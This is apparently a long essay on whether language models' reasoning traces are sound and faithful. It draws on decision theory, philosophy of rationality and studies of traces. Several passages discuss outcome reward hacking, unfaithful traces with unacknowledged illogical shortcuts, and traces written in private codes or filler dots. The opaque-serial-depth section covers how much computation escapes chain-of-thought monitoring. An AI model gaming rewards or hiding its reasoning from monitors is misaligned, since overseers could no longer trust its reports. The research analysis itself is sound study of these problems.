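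Clifton and DiGiovanni's agent avoids the mistake by following a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Roughly, she compares whole plans, and may follow any plan that no other plan beats across her entire range of credences. If p is the probability of rain, the plans have these expected gains:

| Plan | Expected gain | Range for p from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy neither ticket | 0 | 0 |
| Buy both | 0.10 | 0.10 |
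| Buy only the rain ticket | p − 0.45 | −0.15 to 0.25 |
| Buy only the no-rain ticket | 0.55 − p | −0.15 to 0.25 |

Buying both tickets always beats buying neither, so she can't turn down both. Each of the other three plans is best for some values of p, so she may pick any of them, as long as she sticks to it. If she buys only the rain ticket, she acts just like someone with a precise credence of 0.6, though that isn't her credence. She may have tossed a coin or followed some further principle, though choosing the plan with the best worst case would have led her to buy both. A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an essay about this rule, similarly observes that the agent somehow settles on a plan and then acts as though its preferences were complete.

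Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, defends imprecise credences more strongly. He agrees that credences should not expose anyone to a sure loss, but adds that they should allow learning from evidence and should not depend on irrelevant details of how someone presents a problem. He argues that imprecise credences meet these three demands better than precise ones. Whether he is right depends on demands other than avoiding losses, as Clifton and DiGiovanni would expect.

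"Winning" might also mean performing well in the long run. Some methods try various strategies, keep the ones that have done best, and provably approach the best possible performance as the data grow without limit. But these guarantees apply only if the agent can see how well each strategy did and can always try again. Clifton and DiGiovanni want to know, for example, whether some intervention on an advanced AI system would lead to a catastrophe. They have only indirect evidence about such outcomes, and there may be no second attempt after a catastrophe.

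A third meaning is having done well in the past. Their argument here bears on how much a test score is worth. Going with your gut, in their example, may be a good way to judge people's characters but a bad way to pick shares. We trust a track record to the extent that we think whatever produced the earlier successes is still at work. Even a cautious forecaster who relies only on past frequencies has to choose which past cases to count, which requires at least a vague view of which cases came about in similar ways.

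So trust in a track record rests on a belief about the mechanism behind it. If we defend that belief by citing the track record of our own ways of forming beliefs, we then have to justify trusting that record too. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that the justification has to end in principles we accept for reasons other than performance. Occam's razor, which gives less weight to more complicated hypotheses, is one such principle. Its past success can't establish that it will work tomorrow, because the hypothesis that it works until today and then stops fits the same observations. Likewise, a perfect score on the pens puzzles is evidence about new puzzles only if we hold some belief about how the model solves them.

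The last meaning is fit with intuition. Imprecise credences can leave an altruist unable to say whether trying to do good has good effects in the very long run, and some people take this as proof that the approach is wrong. Clifton and DiGiovanni answer that intuitions about which actions have good consequences are useful evidence, but that anyone who rejects a decision rule simply because of what it recommends is no longer judging by consequences. This is the least convincing of their four arguments, because even someone who cares only about consequences has some reason to suspect a theory's assumptions when it recommends something that seems plainly wrong.

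*The learning trap* (2026), an essay written by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and posted by a forum user, uses simulations to test related claims from DiGiovanni's later work. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe option worth zero and ten options of unknown value, about half of them harmful. Over 500 steps, an agent with precise credences earned about 661 on average. An agent with imprecise credences that picked freely whenever it couldn't rank the options earned about 670, which is not a meaningful difference. A third agent had the same imprecise credences but chose the safe option whenever it couldn't rank the others. It chose the safe option at every step in all 300 runs, so it never learned what the other options were worth and earned zero. In one-off decisions without feedback, precise best guesses did no better than coin flips.

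DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction. He claimed that impartial altruism gives no reason to favour any option, including doing nothing, and that people may have other reasons for choosing. He added that exploring pays off only if enough time remains to use what one learns, and that we don't know how much remains. The simulation shows that results can rule out some procedures when there is feedback. But the results could not distinguish between the first two agents, which represent uncertainty in quite different ways.

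### From an unsound trace to an irrational system

If rationality asks for more than good results, someone might argue that an unsound trace shows that a system is irrational even when its answer is correct:

1. A system holds a conclusion rationally only if it holds it for good reasons.
2. The trace states the reasons for which the system holds its conclusion.
3. An unsound trace states bad reasons.
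4. So a system that writes an unsound trace holds its conclusion irrationally.

The third premise is nearly right for the 11 − 1 trace, because the correct figures were in the question, but it isn't true in general. Suppose a model looks up the number of pens per box in a reliable catalogue that contains a misprint. The step it writes is false, so the trace is unsound, but the model has responded properly to its evidence, like the customer whose gin was really petrol. Rationality requires only that the evidence support each step, not that the step be true, so the argument needs to be about traces that are unsupported as well as unsound.

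Instrumentalists, who think that rationality consists in choosing effective means to one's ends, reject the first premise. Qian and He, in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, offer a current example of this approach. They call a reasoning path z perfectly rational if the answer y that it yields satisfies

y ∈ argmax_y E[U(o)],

where U(o) is the utility of the verifier's verdict o on the answer. The steps in z count for nothing except through the answer. "Irrationality" is then a shortfall in utility. On MathArena, a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave at least one correct answer to about 82% of the problems when sampled repeatedly, but only about 57% of its answers were correct. The difference of 25 points is its measured irrationality. By this definition the 11 − 1 trace is perfectly rational.

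*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) objects to equating rationality with maximising utility. If the two were the same, the paper argues, nobody could act rationally but unethically, so a pure maximiser should be called "ethical" and "rational" kept for something more closely connected with reason. The objection works only if the utility in question is a moral standard, which a utility function that awards one point for a correct sum is not.

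Instrumentalists can also explain what is wrong with the hopeful patient's reasoning. Believing what one hopes usually leads to false beliefs, so it is a bad method even when it works. This explanation preserves much of the first premise, since good reasons matter because they tend to lead to true conclusions. But it weakens the case against the system, because the unsound trace becomes a warning that the method may fail elsewhere, and a good enough record on the relevant problems could outweigh that warning. Clifton and DiGiovanni's point about mechanisms applies here too, because the instrumentalist still needs some reason to expect the record to continue.

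The philosopher Niko Kolodny raised a different challenge in 2005 when he asked what reason we have to be rational at all. Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of Ava, an activist who believes she ought to extinguish all human life. If coherence required her to intend what she believes she ought to do, and we always had reason to be coherent, her belief would give her a reason to intend to kill everyone. Many philosophers answer that coherence requires only that she form the intention or give up the belief, but that doesn't explain why coherence as such should matter to her. Kolodny thinks we have no general reason to comply with the requirements of rationality. In his view, they only seem to bind us because we already believe we have conclusive reasons for the attitudes they demand. Bridges (2009) argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that this explanation fails. Kiesewetter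 and Worsnip note that it fits some cases of plain inconsistency poorly, since a person can hold inconsistent beliefs without having any view about her reasons for them.

Kolodny's question doesn't apply to substantive rationality, because it makes no sense to ask what reason we have to do what we have reason to do. So if he is right, a contradiction between two lines of a trace is not a failing in itself, but ignoring the number of pens in the question still is. Kolodny also thinks that rational requirements apply to processes, such as forming or dropping a belief, and not to states. That view suits anyone who wants to examine how a system reached its answer, even though he doubts that we have reason to comply with such requirements.

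The second premise is more vulnerable, because it holds only if the trace is faithful to the system's actual reasoning. People's explanations can also be unfaithful. A good doctor may recognise an illness at once and then, when a student asks, give a muddled explanation that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. This shows that she explains badly, but not how well she diagnosed. Likewise, if a trace is not the system's actual reasoning, the soundness of the trace doesn't establish whether the reasoning was sound.

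If a trace is a report of the model's reasons, an unsound trace might still show a fault, because the model either reasoned from bad steps or misreported how it reached the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues deny that traces are such reports. When a model writes a row of dots before its answer, for example, the dots don't state a reason.

### Whether the norms apply to language models

Something can be irrational only if norms of rationality apply to it. They don't apply to a toaster, so a toaster is neither rational nor irrational. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, call such things *arational* and ask whether language models are among them. They set aside the thin sense in which a system is "rational" whenever it does what it is supposed to do, and ask whether models have beliefs and whether those beliefs ought to cohere.

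Hofweber and colleagues argue that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. If someone falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant, their belief is defective, whereas merely imagining it would not be. A model that has only learned to predict text has a different standard, which is to match the text. It might build an internal picture of the world to do this, but a false picture that predicted the text better would still serve that purpose. They conclude that such a model has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. Further training can change this. If developers reward a model for truthful answers, truth may become part of what its internal states are for, and then those states can be beliefs.

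The same distinction decides whether a model's credences should cohere. Hofweber and colleagues first define a model's credence in a statement p from its answers to the question whether p is the case:

cr(p) = (probability of assenting) / (probability of assenting + probability of dissenting).

Suppose a model is asked whether p is true, and it gives a probability of 0.54 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.36 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.10 to everything else. Leaving out everything else, its credence in p is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.6. It might also have a credence of 0.6 in not-p, although the two should add up to 1. For a model that only predicts text, this need not be a fault, because people write contradictory things and the model is supposed to reflect what they write.

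For a model trained to be truthful, Hofweber and colleagues say that it is a fault, and their argument doesn't involve bets. They measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between credences and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Whichever of p and not-p is true, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52,

while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.50. The coherent pair is closer to the truth in either case. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are more accurate however the world turns out. So anything that aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent, which is also a partial answer to Kolodny.

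Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. They assume that a model's internal states represent the world, which other researchers dispute. Human raters can reward only what they *believe* to be true. And a model trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness is subject to two standards, so when it contradicts itself, it may be reasoning incoherently or accurately reflecting its training text. To separate these explanations, they and others trained a model from scratch on partly synthetic text whose incoherence they could control. The model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in the text, but when the researchers changed what it had learned, its adjustments to its other beliefs fell far short of an ideal reasoner's.

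Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe an account of coherence that raises a further doubt. On this account, part of having a belief is being disposed to revise it when one becomes fully aware that it clashes with another. If a model asserted both that there were 11 pens and that there were 12, and showed no tendency to revise either claim when someone pointed this out, it might not count as believing either, in which case it would be arational, at least about the number of pens.

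Even if coherence norms apply to models, that doesn't yet show that they apply to reasoning traces. Hofweber and colleagues deal mainly with beliefs held at one time, whereas reasoning is a sequence in which earlier steps should support later ones. They doubt that norms for changing beliefs over time apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. That doubt is harder to maintain now than it was in 2024, because many models now search the web and read files while they work.

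Their argument also implies that an outcome reward may well make truth a standard for the states that settle a model's final answer, but it sets no such standard for the steps in between. A false step that reliably helped to produce correct answers would do what training selected it to do, just like a false picture of the world that helped a model to predict text. On this view, norms of rationality could apply to a model's answers without applying to the steps of its trace, just as they don't apply to an act of imagination, unless its developers also trained it to make those steps true.

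## How often correct answers come with unsound traces

A correct answer is evidence that the trace before it is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on how easily the model could have been right anyway. Let s be the share of a model's traces that are sound, and suppose that a sound trace always leads to the correct answer. Let g be the probability that an unsound trace ends in the correct answer too. Out of all attempts, a fraction s is then correct and sound, and a fraction (1 − s)g is correct and unsound. The unsound share of the correct answers is

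(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g).

Suppose that 60% of a model's traces are sound. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and an unsound trace gives the correct one half the time (g = 0.5), 25% of the correct answers have unsound traces. If the answers are three-digit numbers and an unsound trace gives the correct one only once in a thousand times, the share falls to about 0.07%. The share is higher on harder problems, where fewer traces are sound. If only one trace in a thousand is sound, about half of the correct three-digit answers have unsound traces.

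These figures assume that a mistake leads to a random pick from the possible answers, which is seldom true. Later steps may correct an error or never use it. The model may also get a likely answer some other way, such as from a pattern in small cases or a memory of the problem, and write faulty steps that lead to it. In either case, g can be far higher than the number of possible answers would suggest.

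### A model that had seen only sound traces

Puduppully and colleagues measured these quantities in their iGSM experiment, under nearly ideal conditions. They trained a model with 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, from scratch on freshly generated arithmetic problems that needed at most 15 operations. Every training problem came with a valid trace that had no unnecessary steps. They then tested the model on 4,096 new problems at each of several lengths, up to 23 operations.

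A typical problem states how many manatees live in a salt marsh and how many organs of each kind a manatee has, and asks for the total number of organs in the marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers start again from 0 after 22, and 21 + 18 makes 16. A random guess is right one time in 23, or 4.3%. Zero is the most common answer, because a zero anywhere in a chain of multiplications makes the product zero. A program that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

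The model answered 98.8% of the 15-operation problems correctly, 83.3% of those with 20 operations and 58.0% of those with 23. The table shows how many of its traces failed the program's checks.

| Operations | Traces that are invalid | Invalid traces that end correctly | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.2% | 41% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 19.8% | 32% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 29.1% | 33% | 12.5% |
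| 22 | 43.3% | 34% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 57.6% | 32% | 31.6% |

At every length beyond the training range, about a third of invalid traces end in a correct answer. (The 41% at 15 operations comes from only 49 invalid traces.) So the last column rises almost entirely because the model writes more invalid traces on longer problems.

Random guessing would not produce these numbers. At 23 operations, setting g = 1/23 in the formula gives an unsound share of about 6%. Even if invalid traces reached the correct answer 15% of the time, the success rate of always answering 0, the share would be only 17%, about half of what the team found.

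The team also looked at why wrong steps did not lead to wrong answers. At 23 operations, 377 of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers had a step that used the wrong quantities. In 234 of these, the step still gave the right value, for instance because the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one. In 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. In 20, the wrong value reached the answer but did not change it, and in four the model never used the value again.

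In one of the 20, the luck came from how the problem was set up. The model calculated that a park had 15 animals, when it had 6. The problem then defined another quantity as 5 more than the number of animals, and asked for 9 times the difference between the two. That difference is 5 however many animals the park has, so the model's final answer was still correct.

Zeros and coincidentally equal values are more common in arithmetic modulo 23 than in most ordinary problems, so it would be a mistake to apply the figure of one third to other tasks. Errors can still cancel or drop out in any subject.

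### What a reader or a program can detect

A reader can spot some of the failures from the trace alone. The model may use a symbol it never defined, write a line that the program cannot parse, or get a sum wrong. Other failures can be found only by comparing the trace with the problem. If the problem defines a quantity as 7 more than the number of organs in each owl, but the model adds 7 to the number of *cells* in each owl, every line of the trace can still look orderly.

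The comparison was needed to detect 95% of the invalid traces with correct answers at 15 operations, 78% at 20 and 51% at 23. None of these traces failed because of an arithmetic error, at any length, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted every readable one. Most of the failures visible in the trace alone were lines that would not parse.

The program also misses some errors because it does not check how a step combines its quantities. In one example, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in each lizard and the number of lizards by the bones in each crocodile. The program accepted the trace as valid, although the answer was 22 instead of 20. All 20 wrong answers with valid traces at 15 operations involved this kind of error. A similar mix-up that left the total unchanged would count as a valid trace with a correct answer, so the program may miss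 some unsound traces that end in correct answers.

The test is strict in other respects, which raises the figures, but the published counts allow a more lenient calculation. If we ignore traces that fail on form alone, the unsound share of correct answers at 15, 20 and 23 operations becomes 0.5%, 5.9% and 16.2%. If we also accept steps that gave the right value from the wrong quantities, it becomes 0.1%, 2.1% and 6.3%. The share still rises steeply with the number of operations, although its level depends heavily on the test.

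The result does not seem to be an accident of one training run either. A second run was ten points less accurate at 23 operations, but 32% of its correct answers again came with invalid traces. Training for twice as long reduced that share only to 29%.

### Larger models and less certain judges

No program can do this checking for ordinary language, so researchers rely on people or on other models. *ReTraceQA* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) used people to check traces from seven small models (one to eight billion parameters) on four sets of common-sense questions. Three annotators with PhD-level training, who also co-wrote the paper, marked the first error in each of 2,421 traces. On 100 traces that all three marked, their agreement was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

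Between 14.7% and 24.0% of the traces, depending on the question set, contained an error but still reached the correct answer. The paper describes the 24% both as a share of all traces and as a share of flawed traces, but its counts fit the first description. The counts also give the share of correct answers that had flawed traces, which is the measure used in the iGSM figures. The 24.0% comes from a set of 630 yes-or-no questions, so it amounts to 151 traces. The models answered 359 of the 630 correctly, so about 42% of the correct answers came with a flawed trace. On the other three sets, which were multiple-choice, the share was between 24% and 31%.

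The conversion matters because Molfese and colleagues deliberately chose a balanced mix of right and wrong answers, which affects any percentage of all traces but has much less effect on a percentage of those with correct answers. The figure is higher for yes-or-no questions, as one would expect because they are easier to guess, although the question sets also differ in other ways.

The most common errors were false or unverifiable statements about the world, followed by bad inferences. When asked which colour of car upholstery would be more comfortable in a desert, one model correctly described ecru as almost white but then wrote that it would not reflect much heat. The annotators marked any false step, even one that did not affect the answer, such as a false remark about an option the model would have rejected anyway. These figures therefore probably overstate how many traces were unsound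 in the sense used here.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students, leaving out those whose answers are easy to guess. They searched the correct solutions for "unfaithful illogical shortcuts", which are plainly invalid steps that the solution depends on and that the model never acknowledges.

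One problem is to find the positive whole numbers n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the correct answer, n = 1. It found a solution for n = 1 and tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, but the trace contains no such examination.

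Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its ordinary mode used a shortcut of this kind in 13 of 69 correct solutions (18.8%). When it wrote a long trace first, it did so in 5 of 114 (4.4%). DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, did so in 3 of 81 (3.7%), and its reasoning model, R1, in 2 of 172 (1.2%). These rates are rough because there are so few cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the 18.8% runs from 10% to 29%. All of these models are well behind those now in use.

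Arcuschin and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, and their definition leaves out subtler gaps. They also considered whether the models had seen these problems in training, but shortcuts still appeared on problems from the 2024 competition, which took place after the models' training data ended. When they had Claude try the 13 affected problems again, twice each, 17 of the 26 attempts contained shortcuts, and 5 of those 17 reached the correct answer. That is a high success rate for answers chosen because they are hard to guess. It is probably inflated, because a shortcut had worked on these problems before, but it suggests that the model often had the answer, or a likely candidate, before it had an argument.

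In the first stage of judging, a model answered eight questions about each step. In the second, one of the researchers read every response the model had flagged. The second stage was essential. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked its own 69 correct solutions for illogical steps, it caught all 13 with confirmed shortcuts but also flagged 40 others. A later and stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 24 of the 69, apparently before any human review. The paper reports that this model and the original judge agreed on 98.3% of individual steps. Since the great majority of steps are fine, two judges can agree that often and still differ widely on how many solutions contain a bad one.

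That should make one cautious about a figure in *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) that looks widely applicable. Ye and colleagues sampled 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, and had Claude check them for flaws. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses. Ye and colleagues call such audits an approximate signal that cannot fully replace careful human judgment.

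Some idea of the possible error comes from the common-sense study. Its best automatic judge, OpenAI's o1-mini, caught about 90% of the flawed traces when it could see the correct answer. It also rejected between 15% and 23% of the traces that the human experts had passed. If a judge catches a fraction d of the flawed traces and wrongly flags a fraction f of the good ones, and the true flawed share is u, it will report

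d·u + f·(1 − u).

Claude's error rates on mathematics may not match o1-mini's on common sense. But if d were 0.9 and f were 0.18, a reported share of 26.28% would correspond to a true share of about 12%. With the same d and no false alarms, the true share would be about 29%. Both shares are too high to ignore, and the second is more than twice the first.

### Why outcome rewards let unsound traces through

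An outcome reward ignores the trace, and the effect of this is easiest to see in a problem where luck is common. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, use *parity* as an example of step-by-step reasoning. The model sees a string of bits, each 0 or 1. Certain positions in the string matter, and the model has to learn which. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. A trace can compute this one position at a time:

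z_t = z_{t−1} ⊕ x_{i_t},

where z_t is the running result, starting from 0, x_{i_t} is the bit at the t-th position that matters, and ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

Suppose the string is 1 0 1 1 0 1 and only positions 1, 3 and 4 matter. The running parity is 1, 0, 1, so the answer is 1. A model that reads position 6 instead of position 4 makes a wrong step but still answers 1, because both positions contain a 1. It would answer incorrectly on a string where those two bits differed. If each bit is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, a model that reads one, two or three wrong positions gets the right answer exactly half the time.

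Now suppose that 60% of a model's attempts read the right positions. Of the rest, half are lucky, so 80% of all attempts are correct and a quarter of the correct ones are unsound. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Under DeepSeek's training formula, every correct attempt, whether lucky or sound, has an advantage of

(1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.5,

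and every wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.8) / 0.4 = −2.

Over many strings, however, the unsound attempts do worse. Half of them get 0.5 and half get −2, for an average of −0.75, while the sound attempts always get 0.5. So training will tend to make the wrong positions less likely. In general, the average advantage of sound attempts exceeds that of unsound ones by

(1 − g) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The pressure towards soundness weakens as g gets closer to 1. If an error never changes the answer on any training problem, an outcome reward gives the model no reason to stop making it.

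Ye and colleagues start from essentially the same calculation. In the notation used here, the expected reward is

s + (1 − s)g = (1 − g)s + g.

They conclude that a model can increase its reward without reasoning any better, which they call outcome reward hacking. The formula supports this only if training can change g, because with g fixed, the reward rises only when s does. But a model may also learn to guess better, which raises g. At s = 0.6 and g = 0.5, raising g by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the expected reward, nearly as much as the 0.05 gained by raising s by 0.1. In parity with random bits, g cannot exceed one half, but it can rise much further in competition mathematics, where a model can learn what answers tend to look like or generalise from small cases.

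Luck matters most at the beginning of training. When three of ten bits matter, there are 120 possible sets of positions. A model that picks a set at random is sound once in 120 attempts but correct about half the time, so roughly 98% of rewarded answers have unsound traces. Bu and colleagues show that, in their model of the problem, the chance of finding a complete correct chain shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer. They prove that with training on short chains first and then on longer ones, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially. Such a curriculum gives some of the benefit of checking steps while still using a reward of 0 or 1.

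Outcome rewards are not the only cause of unsound traces. The iGSM model learned from valid traces, with no reward for answers reached in any other way, and still produced invalid traces on long problems. Models trained with outcome rewards can also produce sounder traces than models trained without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models took fewer illogical shortcuts in their reasoning versions, which Arcuschin and colleagues treat as the versions trained with verifiable rewards. The comparison is not controlled, since those versions also write longer traces and solve more problems. Arcuschin and colleagues expect illogical shortcuts to persist in future models unless training methods change, because present methods do not reward correct intermediate steps.

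### What process rewards change

One way to reduce unsound traces is to reward the reasoning steps. Uesato and colleagues tried this in 2022 on school mathematics problems, with people labelling the errors in solutions. According to Puduppully and colleagues' summary, rewarding steps gave about the same rate of wrong final answers as rewarding outcomes, but fewer of the correct answers came from wrong steps.

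In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues used human labels on a harder set of problems to train a process reward model, a separate model that scores each step. Ye and colleagues report that this model was significantly better than one trained on final answers alone, especially at choosing the best of several solutions.

Labelling every step by hand is expensive. A popular substitute is to take a partly finished solution, let a model complete it several times, and count how often the completions reach the correct answer. This costs less, but it measures whether a step is useful rather than whether it is true. In parity, a wrong step would still score about one half. In iGSM, a wrong value that the next line multiplies by zero could receive a perfect score.

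Adding scores for reasoning steps to the outcome reward can make a model less accurate than using the outcome reward alone. When Ye and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model learned to write long, repetitive solutions full of steps that scored well, which raised the average score per step. Its average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for outcome rewards alone. For a three-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family, accuracy was 15.7%, compared with 23.6%. Ye and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy partly to the scoring model's errors on unfamiliar responses, which become more common as training changes what the model being trained writes.

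Their own method, called PROF, uses the scores only to choose which responses the model learns from. For each problem the model writes more solutions than it needs, for example 16 when 8 will be used. The procedure then:

- separates the correct solutions from the incorrect ones;
- ranks the correct solutions by the average score of their steps and keeps the best;
- drops incorrect solutions, at random or by score, so as to keep the two groups as nearly equal in size as possible.

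The reward still depends only on the final answer, so a long-winded solution can benefit from its step scores only by being kept. The procedure also penalises solutions with too many steps.

PROF is a rather weak filter for unsound traces. When Ye and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions, they removed about 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%. By their figures, using PROF this way would lower the flawed share of correct solutions from 26% to about 18%.

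Training with PROF gives slightly better results than training with outcome rewards alone. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 51.7% accuracy with the better version of PROF and 49.9% with outcome rewards. Among correct answers to test problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 6% with PROF and 8% with outcome rewards. The figure before training was 26%, but those responses were to different problems, so it's unclear how much of the fall was due to training. PROF also requires extra computation to generate and score additional solutions. With the same computing budget for both methods, PROF was still nearly two percentage points more accurate.

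Ye and colleagues offer further evidence that the steps improved. They selected problems that both models had solved, restarted each solution from its intermediate steps, and found that PROF's steps led to the correct answer more often, by 9% to 37% depending on the problem set. Like the automatic labels, this test measures usefulness, so it shows that PROF's partial solutions are better places to continue from. Claude's audit is more direct evidence about soundness, and it found a difference of two percentage points.

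*Reward Granularity in RLVR*, a small experiment from 2026, gives mixed evidence on process rewards. It compares several rewards on a model with half a billion parameters, using school mathematics problems. The process reward compares the calculation in each step with a reference solution. Training on that reward alone gave 63.7% accuracy on 1,319 test problems, compared with 53.8% for an outcome reward. Uesato and colleagues had found no such gain in final-answer accuracy.

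The paper's abstract also says that process rewards lead to more valid steps, but training with the process reward alone produced fewer valid traces (10 of 45) than training with the outcome reward (18 of 45). A mixture that gave the process reward 90% of the weight did best, with 27. The 45 problems were chosen to cover a range of difficulty, and the totals include traces with wrong answers. The gap between 10 and 18 could be partly chance, but the gap between 10 and 27 is harder to explain that way.

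Despite a penalty for excessive length, the model trained on process rewards alone wrote traces that averaged over six steps longer than the reference solution and often contradicted themselves. This is probably because the reward checked each calculation separately, and a step can match a line in a reference solution without following from the step before it. Mixing process and outcome rewards was not reliably better. With 10% weight on the process and 90% on the outcome, accuracy was 49.3%, lower than with the outcome reward alone.

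Scoring steps is even harder outside mathematics. Molfese and colleagues used their common-sense traces to test five process reward models built for mathematics. On the largest question set, one model accepted 95% of the sound traces but located the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones. General-purpose models did better, but even o1-mini located the first error in only 45% to 62% of flawed traces without the correct answer. Training on such scores would leave many unsound steps unpenalised and penalise some sound ones.

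## Whether a model needs sound steps to reach correct answers

A model may have to write something down before it can solve a hard problem, but that doesn't mean it has to write a sound derivation. Imagine a model that cannot both multiply and subtract in one round of computation. To solve the pens problem, it has to write the total first and take away two in a later round. Suppose training has left it with an odd habit: it writes totals one lower than they are and adds the one back when it reads them. It writes:

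> Three boxes of four pens make 11 pens. 11 − 2 = 10.

Both sentences are false, so the trace is unsound. But the model could not have reached 10 without it, and if someone changed both 11s to 19, the model would answer 18. Theoretical work on language models mostly addresses how much a model has to write. Experiments are needed to determine whether the writing has to be sound, and several groups have tested this by training models on deliberately wrong traces.

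### How far one pass can go

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, using the results of the layers below. A single pass can therefore do much work in parallel, but only a limited number of steps in sequence. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes, which enters there in the next pass.

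Some long calculations need few sequential steps because many parts can be done at the same time. Eight numbers can be added in three rounds by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. A thousand numbers take only ten rounds. Other problems, such as planning a series of actions whose effects are uncertain, seem to need many sequential steps. The proof that they do depends on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

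According to a summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that how much written steps add to what a transformer can solve depends on how many steps it may write. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues also proved that written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise require more layers as the problems grew.

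These theorems are about what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, but training may not find those weights. They also don't require the written steps to make sense to a reader. The steps could be in a private code, such as the one in the pens example, as long as later rounds could decode it.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a way to measure how much a model can do without writing. They treat the model as a circuit, a network of simple operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The depth of a function f is

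Depth(f) = min_C max_P length(P),

where C ranges over circuits that compute f and P over the paths from input to output in each circuit. The circuits must also be of reasonable size. Otherwise a giant lookup table, like the one in Block's imagined machine, would count as a shallow circuit for any function.

They then mark some points in the computation as interpretable, usually the tokens that the model reads and writes. *Opaque serial depth* is the greatest depth between such points, or roughly the number of operations that can run in sequence without leaving anything to read. Nobody can search every possible circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound is 4,490 for the version with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. Longer texts hardly matter. For the smaller model the bound is

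4,370 + 8 log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds only 8.

The result depends heavily on which points count as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a more specific rule. Tokens count if the model first learned to use them by imitating material that people can understand, and if its developers have neither added new kinds of output nor altered the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. For an ordinary transformer, their version of the measure is roughly

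L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width of each layer and S the length of the text. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about

60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920.

In latent reasoning, a model passes its internal state from one round to the next without turning it into words. If the model above did this for 1,000 rounds, its depth would be about 4.9 million. Sheffield and colleagues find that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and that depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly made models compute for longer by having them write more.

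The reasoning traces of OpenAI's Astra, which reportedly makes repeated internal passes, are much harder to monitor than those of its predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, though greater depth may have contributed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra is less than twice as deep as GPT-4. But OpenAI's models in between may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

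Opaque serial depth is an upper limit that a model may be unable to reach. It is also weak evidence about whether a trace is sound. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as interpretable even if later training makes the trace garbled, because they want a measure that developers can calculate before training starts. A model with low depth must therefore write during a long enough calculation, but people may be unable to follow what it writes.

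### Rows of dots

If a model needs only more parallel computation, its trace may not need to contain any reasoning. In 2024 Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained models to write repeated filler tokens, such as dots, in place of a chain of thought. According to a summary by Puduppully and colleagues, models that wrote dots did almost as well as models that wrote a chain of thought on a synthetic task related to 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. This problem can easily be split into parallel parts, because a model can check different triples at different dots.

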